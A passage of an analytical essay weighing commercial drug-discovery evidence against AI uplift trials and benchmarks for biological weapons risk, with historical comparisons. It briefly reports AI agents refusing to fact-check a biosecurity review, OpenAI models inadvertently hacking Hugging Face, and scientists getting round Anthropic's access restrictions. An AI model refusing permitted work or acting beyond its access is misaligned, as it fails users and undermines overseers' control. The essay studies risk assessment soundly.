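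The curve also describes the gain per person, while the total effect depends on how many people attempt the task. In the table, someone with some training gains about three times as much as a novice on the documented task, so novices would have the larger total effect if more than about three times as many of them attempted it. Wiblin pointed out that amateurs are more numerous, but they may also give up sooner.

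Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than novices. Moulange suspects that developers focused on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit for trials. By his account, the trials published by early 2026 showed that AI gave growing help to biologists with PhDs but little to novices.

If people with middling skill gain most, students may be a better comparison for attackers than drug companies are. A doctoral student knows enough to use a model's advice but still often gets stuck. Moulange has heard from students who found it transformational to have a patient assistant available at any hour, when their professor might meet them once a month. He knows of no regular survey of how much AI helps working scientists, and he thinks one would be valuable, partly as a possible proxy for how much AI could help malicious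 people. The share of students' experiments that work, or the time a new student takes to get a first usable result, would be a much better proxy than the number of new drugs.

### New molecules and known ones

The best-known case of drug-discovery software producing something dangerous dates from 2022. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, reported with two arms-control specialists that the company's software could propose toxic molecules as well as medicines. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 toxic molecules within hours and predicted that some were more toxic than a known nerve agent.

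Nobody made any of the molecules or measured how toxic they were. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers decided on ethical grounds to go no further. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice.

Urbina said that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before", which supports the idea that the two fields share skills. An article reposted by Giving Compass drew the broader lesson that any system good enough to identify safe drugs will also be good at identifying very dangerous ones. The overlap premise is the reverse, that software good at finding toxic molecules would also be good at finding medicines. A medicine has to meet many more requirements than a poison, so the study gives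 no reason to think this.

Weak commercial impact better supports a narrower inference about predicting toxicity. A company that could reliably predict which new molecules will harm people could avoid many expensive failures, but the chemist Derek Lowe thinks AI has left this problem largely unsolved. If he is right, many of the 40,000 predictions may be wrong, and the drug industry's continuing trouble with toxicity is a good reason to doubt them.

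Lisa Jarvis made a similar argument in a 2022 column carried by The Japan Times. She wrote that AI was unlikely to come up with entirely new kinds of chemical weapons because it had not yet proved good at inventing new kinds of drugs. This is the most plausible form of the absence argument, because it compares one kind of invention with another. But it is at least partly out of date, since the AI-designed drug rentosertib has now reached Phase 3.

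The same column quotes Lowe's retort that nobody needs a new compound to cause havoc, because known ones are bad enough. Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge, also notes that plenty of toxins are already well known. This is a sensible answer to alarm about AI inventing new poisons, but it also makes AI's failure to invent new drugs less reassuring. If an attacker doesn't need a new compound, AI's record at inventing them is weak evidence of whether it can help that attacker.

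Developers have mostly worried about known threats. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that AI was not yet creating entirely new biological threats and that the company was more worried about people replicating what experts already know well (Fortune, 2025).

### Can a chatbot teach laboratory skill?

A novice can become more skilled. How quickly they could do so with a model's help depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

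Historians of weapons programmes and many practising biologists consider tacit knowledge a formidable barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a written protocol contains only part of what its writers know, and cites the Soviet programme, where one site with full instructions still needed years of work and visits from the original scientists. Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it, and some is held collectively by teams and organisations. On this view, AI's advice is just more written information, and a user without the relevant background can't tell when it is wrong.

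Olvera describes biology as an apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences. Students may need more than 50 attempts to transfer a liquid properly with a pipette, a very precise dropper. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

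In October 2026, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, replied that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that following a procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. They point to the large number of biology graduates and to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

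These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret, because graduates and competition teams have teachers, equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes. But one reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, thought it exaggerated how delicate the work is and that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of it.

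Jasper Götting, also of SecureBio, gives a different reason to doubt the barrier. He told Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience. A language model can store those facts, which might explain why one outscored most expert virologists on a written test of troubleshooting. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but not all of it.

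The two sides disagree partly because they study different tasks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies whole weapons programmes and criticises other analysts for considering only the first stage. Jia and colleagues ask whether a non-expert could carry out laboratory procedures. An amateur might manage more of the laboratory work than the historians expect and still be far from a working weapon. The historical cases also mostly involve people who had documents but no one to ask. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, so those failures may make the work look harder than it would be for someone with a chatbot, though they remain good evidence that instructions alone are not enough.

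Whichever side is right, a shortage of AI-designed drugs is weak evidence about whether AI could help an attacker. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, it would stop them even if AI were producing dozens of medicines a year, so the reason for reassurance is the difficulty of laboratory work. If Jia and colleagues are right, novices mostly need help with basics, which drug companies have no use for.

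Robots are an exception. Companies already run automated laboratories, but experts have to tune them carefully for each kind of work. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected that AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. Drug companies would be among the first to buy such machines. As long as those companies still need experts to set up every new procedure, an amateur is unlikely to have a robot that can work without an expert.

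### Where the absence argument has most force

Weak commercial impact counts least against the claim that AI helps non-experts with known hazards, because non-experts need basic help that companies don't, and they don't need the novelty that companies pay for. It counts most against the claim that AI helps experts design new hazards, since this work most closely resembles drug discovery.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats weapons development and legitimate research as closely related. It counts its models' performance on a test of beneficial computational biology as relevant evidence about whether they could help people make novel weapons. It also warns that safeguards broad enough to cover every use this threat might involve could seriously slow legitimate research.

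According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons had narrowed by August to whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise" involved. Drug companies compete for scarce experts, so they would have good reason to notice a model that could replace some of them. But thezvi objects that the narrower wording leaves out other ways a model might help. A model that made a skilled team faster without replacing anyone could add to the danger and be much harder to detect in a company's results.

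The type of hazard affects how strongly a lack of industry disruption counts against dangerous capability. In the earlier fast-adoption example, suppose the chance that industry could also use the skills behind the uplift is 0.2 for a non-expert using a known hazard and 0.95 for an expert designing a new one. The other three factors stay at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chance that AI disrupts the industry by some unrelated route is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. A lack of disruption then lowers a 30% probability of hazardous uplift to about 28% in the non-expert case and about 18% in the expert case.

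The second figure is a worthwhile reduction, but it assumes that companies adopt useful models quickly and that enough time has passed for the results to show. For new designs, this means looking at early laboratory results, which the figures from Chai and Biohub suggest have been improving. In September 2025, scientists also reported using an AI model trained on genomes to design new viruses that infect bacteria, some of which, Moulange says, outperformed the best natural ones. These results don't establish that AI can help an expert design a new hazard, but they weaken the argument from absence for new designs, the one area where it would be substantial evidence.

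## What direct tests of AI assistance have found

Researchers can measure something close to hazardous uplift by giving some people a language model and the internet, giving others only the internet, and comparing how well the two groups do harmless tasks that resemble part of an attacker's work. The result doesn't depend on how quickly companies adopt new tools or how long a drug takes to win approval, but it is affected by who takes part and how well the tasks represent the attacker's work.

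### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had hardly any laboratory experience. The research non-profit Active Site began the trial in June 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much they could help without safeguards.

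The participants attempted five tasks that used low-risk materials to imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no teacher or written procedure. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could repeat failed attempts as time allowed. The scientists judging the results did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group did so. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

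| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group. Over the whole trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

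Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step, except the last step of assembling DNA. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The results for the 21 steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that AI helped novices somewhat with starting and making progress, even if it seldom got them to the end.

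The participants' conversations with the models help explain this. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group therefore placed its first orders sooner than the other group but did not order the correct materials more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

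### What so few completions can detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 12% and 27%. Only nine people finished in total, so two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

The paper estimates that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures can be used in the same formula as the sensitivity of a commercial indicator. Suppose someone initially gave a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds and a 70% chance that it did nothing. The result would be non-significant about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and at least 95% of the time if it did nothing. The likelihood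 ratio of a non-significant result is therefore about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, and the 30% falls to about 22%. If the 30% was for a tripling instead, it falls to about 11%. The actual counts are a little more reassuring than non-significance alone, because the AI group had a slightly lower completion rate. By a rough calculation, they lower the probability of a doubling to about 15%.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 and the upper limit 2.62. So AI probably did not make novices three times as likely to succeed, but it could have made them twice as likely. The model's estimates for the hard tasks also rely on results from the easier ones, where more people succeeded.

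The work was in some ways easier than an attacker's would be, because the laboratory and materials were provided and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was also harder in some ways, or at least less like a determined attempt. The participants were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour, they had 156 hours in all, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. In a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. The co-author also reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

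More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic laboratory techniques take weeks, not years, to learn. But fewer than one in fourteen of the group finished the core sequence, which is closer to what the historians of weapons programmes would have predicted.

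The few earlier laboratory studies of this kind were smaller or shorter. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a first-attempt advantage at least this large for the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have shown an effect. They think small studies like theirs are more useful for observing how people use AI. For example, they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT that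 could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

### Written and computer-based tests

AI looks much more capable on written tests. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in virology laboratories, often with a photograph. The questions rely on practical knowledge that is hard to find online, and a correct answer requires picking out every true statement from a list. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, outscored 94% of them.

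A model's high score doesn't show that a novice can make use of the model, so SecureBio and the data company Scale AI tested people using models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. On one set, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, including this one.

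Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. They summarise this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1, but novices with AI got most of the questions wrong.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did most of the written tasks. Some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have been better at using AI than an ordinary beginner. However, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49% and the novices using them scored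 25%. People with more skill at using AI might therefore gain more than these novices did.

On one task set, a long virology problem, AI didn't help at all. People without it scored 58% and people with it 53%. For this set alone, the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the right information to interpreting it. If they are right, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding information, which is a real benefit but one that an attacker with a good library would need less. (The researchers had also accidentally left out part of this task's instructions, so it is a shaky basis for any conclusion.)

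Other tests of troubleshooting give mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in 2025 that models had become better than biologists with PhDs at giving troubleshooting advice. But when OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Codex on troubleshooting written laboratory protocols, the model scored 43.8%, below the experts' 54%.

### Trials with trained biologists

The S-curve of skill against success implies that people with some training should gain more from AI than complete beginners. An early trial by OpenAI in 2024 found weak evidence of this. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked on written plans, with or without a version of GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and of the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

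More recent models have made a bigger difference. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic ran two similar trials for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. In one, graders counted the critical failures in each written protocol, meaning mistakes that would stop it from working. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the company's report, protocols averaged 11.6 critical failures with only the internet, 6.5 with the earlier Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

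Removing nearly two-thirds of the critical failures is a large improvement, but a protocol with four critical failures still doesn't work. An experienced biologist might notice and fix the remaining failures at the bench, while a beginner probably couldn't. The trial assessed only written protocols, so it didn't test this.

As of mid-2026, nobody had published a trial that measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. This is a serious gap because the novice trials test the people least able to use a model's advice. If trained people benefit from a new capability before beginners do, a trial with beginners gives a late warning. The METR post notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from each other far more than beginners do, so two randomly chosen groups are hard to compare. One solution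 would be to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that expert's two results.

### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

Anthropic has to decide whether a model is dangerous before anyone can run an eight-week trial. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

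Uncertainty about whether AI can help with new weapons has grown as models have become more capable. In June, Anthropic wrote that its judgment about new weapons was "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it reached the same two conclusions about Opus 5 as it had about earlier models, that it could help with known weapons but not with new ones. It considered the help from the smaller Sonnet 5 to be limited.

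In the first judgment, Anthropic treats several of its models as able to help people with only basic training, although the best laboratory evidence, the Active Site trial, found little benefit to novices. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, about a year older than the ones Anthropic is describing. The standards also differ, since Hong and colleagues looked for a statistically significant effect, whereas Anthropic acts when it can no longer rule out a danger. If a model doubled a novice's chances of success, it would fit Anthropic's description, but the trial would probably not have detected the effect.

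### Five cases from real use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how some people chose to use Claude outside any experiment. Its biology section covers five cases, three involving viruses and two involving venoms or toxins. In all five, working scientists had got round the company's restrictions on where people can use Claude. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that anyone intended harm.

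The amount of help varied widely. In one case, safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models restricted a virologist to its weaker ones, which Anthropic judged to have given limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had built its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, whereas these users were experts working on new molecules with plausible medical uses.

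Specialists disagree about how worrying this is. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, says in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, that the cases don't show whether the research was connected to a weapons programme, and that scientists might evade restrictions just because they want the best tools for their careers. Anthropic did not present the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

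The cases are poor evidence about uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. They are better evidence that trained biologists find the models useful, since people went to considerable trouble to keep using them, in one case for weeks and over thousands of messages. A customer's continued payments are similar evidence that a commercial product is useful, but these users were hiding from the company, and none of their work would show up in a count of new drugs.

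### How good are the tests?

In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked at what eight AI companies had published about biological tests of their models. They found nothing from four, and they judged that the tests from the other four gave no strong evidence that language models could enable an amateur to develop a weapon. Most of the standard question sets had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from the next. Ho and Berg also doubted what the scores meant, because a model that fails a biology quiz probably can't help anyone much, but one that passes may still be little use in a laboratory. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Commercial disruption has the opposite weakness as an indicator, because its absence is only weak evidence that models lack dangerous capabilities.

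Secrecy is another problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one human trial at Anthropic and none at six other developers. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial contributed to Anthropic's 2025 decision on stricter safeguards. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet group's score, which was 25%. This would seem to require a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not published the scale or grading criteria that might explain it.

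McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that company reports often leave out basic details of their chemical and biological tests, and proposed a common standard for reporting them. For example, companies would state in advance which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Publishing the details of such a test might help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive parts to an independent body, which would then vouch for them publicly.

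The tests have improved since Ho and Berg called for trials in physical laboratories. The Active Site trial started within weeks. In a study for RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) agree that many test questions are no longer informative, but find that a harder set still distinguishes newer models from older ones. The recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that specialists think are relevant to real risks. The old tests have become too easy, but that doesn't mean progress has stopped or can't be measured.

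Tests of whether AI could help experts make something new are further behind. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September judgment, notes that the company's newest automated test for this danger dates from May 2026. It asks for new tests developed with outside groups, more tests with human participants, and independent assessments of risk.

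*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers to see how far scores on these tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. He tried to have AI agents check the facts in his review, but nearly every model ended up refusing because of the subject, so he went back to checking it himself. The test scores above give the probability of answering a question, and the laboratory trials give the probability of finishing a task. Neither includes the chance that someone wants to cause harm, obtains what they need and avoids being caught.

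The laboratory trials are also slow. According to the METR post, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year to organise and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker written tests are still a reasonable guide. It describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and another set of biology questions $2.9 million.

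### Beside the commercial record

The novice trial and the shortage of AI-designed medicines both suggest that AI has made little difference so far, while the written tests suggest it has made a large one. A supporter of the absence argument could fairly say that the two kinds of evidence closest to the physical world agree.

The trial seems to be much better evidence about novices than the drug industry's output, although it had little power to detect an effect. In the earlier example of non-experts and a known hazard, a lack of disruption lowered the probability of hazardous uplift only from 30% to about 28%, even assuming fast adoption. The eight-week trial, with nine completions, lowers the probability of a doubling to between 15% and 22%. The comparison is rough because the two hypotheses aren't identical.

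The novices' results and the weak commercial impact may have a common cause, so combining them adds less evidence than it appears to. Physical laboratory work is difficult and slow. It stopped most of the novices whether or not they had AI, and it also limits how fast a company can turn a good idea into a medicine. Both indicators might therefore show little effect from AI even if a model had excellent knowledge of biology.

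Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model knows enough to be of real help with dangerous work. They also think there is a 50% chance that the difficulty of laboratory work would hide this knowledge from both the trial and the industry. If it doesn't, the trial and the industry each have an 80% chance of revealing the knowledge, and neither ever gives a false alarm. One disappointing result lowers the 30% to about 20%, and a second lowers it only to 18%. If the two results were independent, the second would have lowered it to 13%.

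The cause is only partly shared between drug companies and the novices in Cambridge. Drug companies employ people who can already do the laboratory work, and much of their delay comes from human trials, which the novices did not have to run. Three high scores on the written tests are weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because SecureBio helped produce several of the tests, they cover similar models, and all of them reward the kind of answer that language models are good at giving.

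If the difficulty of laboratory work stops novices from using a model's knowledge, it reduces novice uplift, and the Active Site result is good news for as long as that lasts. But the result is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. A trained biologist already has the practical skills the novices were missing, and Anthropic's trials suggest that such a person can get considerably more out of a model, at least on written tasks.

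## Cases where market signals misled, and where they informed

Cases where the actual capability later became known offer another way to judge commercial signals. In some, a dangerous capability existed while industry had gained little or nothing from it. In others, investment and enthusiasm far exceeded results. In at least one, share prices made it possible to infer a military secret.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

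In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the dates of the discoveries.

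There seems to have been no commercial sign beforehand. If anything, commercial behaviour suggested there was plenty of time, since both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption several years from now. They have since brought that forward to the first half of 2027.

The early public signs came from research. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that Anthropic published more cryptographic work a few days before the government's first warning, though the company says the December weaknesses are unrelated to that work.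 AI had also been solving hard problems in mathematics, and in a statement on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies linked this to digital security. Someone who followed mathematics would therefore have been more likely to anticipate the news than someone who followed sales of security software.

The best candidate for an early market signal is the price of bitcoin, which depends on people trusting its cryptographic signatures. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts the price on 5 December at about half its level on 4 November and about a third below its high on 1 December. Bitcoin must therefore have lost roughly a quarter of its value in the four weeks before the warning. Somebody who knew about the discoveries could have been selling, but there is no public evidence that anyone was. The Korea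 Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) also describes a difficult economy and a slide that began from a record high in October 2025. Because the price had already been falling for a year, it was not much use for dating a laboratory discovery.

Prices moved quickly after the government's announcement. On 3 December, bitcoin fell by more than 12%, while shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by 13.5% and 14%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled*. The joint statement two days later lifted bitcoin from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the gain was gone by mid-afternoon.

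These moves show that investors took the warning seriously, but they add little information about what the models can do. Traders didn't know which algorithms were weak, and still don't. They also reacted strongly to a false rumour. On 4 December, the investor Martin Shkreli posted that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can. Inquisitr reported that three quantum computer makers each lost more than 10% of their share value that day. OpenAI denied having such a proof.

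### Models that nobody outside can use

The cryptography case shows that no commercial indicator can detect the capability of an unreleased model. Companies cannot adopt such a model, however useful it would be to them.

Suppose the question is whether the most capable model in existence gives hazardous uplift, and there is a 50% chance that this model has not yet been released. That would halve the probabilities of visible disruption in the earlier fast-adoption example, to about 0.20 if the model is dangerous and 0.075 if it isn't. A lack of disruption would then lower a 30% probability of hazardous uplift to 27%, rather than to 23% as before.

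Partial releases have a similar effect. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached what the company calls a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. Ordinary customers' results with Astra would therefore understate what the full model could do.

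A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do beforehand, when there are no customers to observe. An unreleased model doesn't yet give outsiders hazardous uplift, provided that nobody steals it and no employee misuses it, but other developers may soon reach the same capability. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

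Secrecy can also extend from the model to the research. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, complains that the experts who could explain the cryptographic findings are staying quiet. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. Published research gave the earliest warning in this case, but there may be less of it in the next.

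### Finding flaws in software

AI's ability to find security flaws in software was much easier to foresee, at least for people who followed security leaderboards and contests. In mid-2025, a system built by the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. That August, teams in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used AI systems to find 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that were already in the code.

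But the most conspicuous sign was the large number of confident, worthless bug reports that people were writing with chatbots and sending to volunteers who maintain free software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 largely because of them. Anyone who judged AI by the average report they received would have concluded that it was a nuisance.

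Three months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software without human help. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same article reported on a letter in which companies predicted that AI cyberattacks would become more frequent and more complicated.

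The average bug report was a bad indicator of AI capability because most reports came from the least skilled people using the cheapest tools. The best results were public and far more informative. Biology may have a similar problem, since the average scientist could find a chatbot disappointing while a few laboratories find one very useful.

This case also somewhat supports the premise that industry benefits no later than attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before others found them. They had access first because Anthropic chose to restrict the release. If it had published the model openly, both sides would have had access on the same day.

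### Bombs before power stations

Nuclear fission is the clearest exception to the idea that commercial use comes before military use. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann produced the decisive evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States used it to destroy two cities in August 1945, when no one had yet sold electricity from a nuclear reactor.

In 1950, no nuclear plant was selling electricity, so an observer who judged the power of fission by its sales would have concluded that it had none. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951, and a small Soviet plant at Obninsk began supplying a power grid in 1954. Britain opened the much larger Calder Hall in 1956, mainly to make plutonium for weapons. The first full-scale American plant built only for civilian electricity, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957.

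The premise that commercial impact comes before dangerous capability failed for nuclear technology because a government at war values an explosion highly, even if it costs far more than getting the same energy from coal. A power station has to run safely for decades at a price customers will pay. American law also delayed industry by barring companies from owning reactors until 1954, so weak commercial results partly reflected the government's view of how dangerous the technology was.

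Fission weapons preceded a nuclear industry because a state paid for them. The wartime project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, so it is a poor model for a lone attacker with a chatbot. The case is more relevant to whether AI could help state weapons programmes, and much less to whether it could help novices.

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Earl Warren also treated an absence as ominous in his reasoning about sabotage, but Flyorov had good reason to do so. Physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission until recently, and it was hard to think of an innocent reason for so many of them to stop at once.

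### A weapons programme beside a weak drug industry

The Soviet Union ran what was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. From the early 1970s, part of the programme operated behind Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that also did some real work on medicines and vaccines. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but they learned the programme's extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

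Over the same period, the Soviet Union's civilian drug industry was weak. The country imported a large share of its medicines, and patients often couldn't get ordinary ones. Someone applying the absence argument would have taken this weakness as evidence that the country could not have a serious biological weapons programme.

The overlap premise probably held, since the programme employed microbiologists and engineers who could have made medicines. The adoption premise failed because Soviet drug factories had no competitors and little to gain from a better product, while the state could assign its scientists and equipment wherever it liked. Drug shortages were due more to the state's priorities than to a lack of ability.

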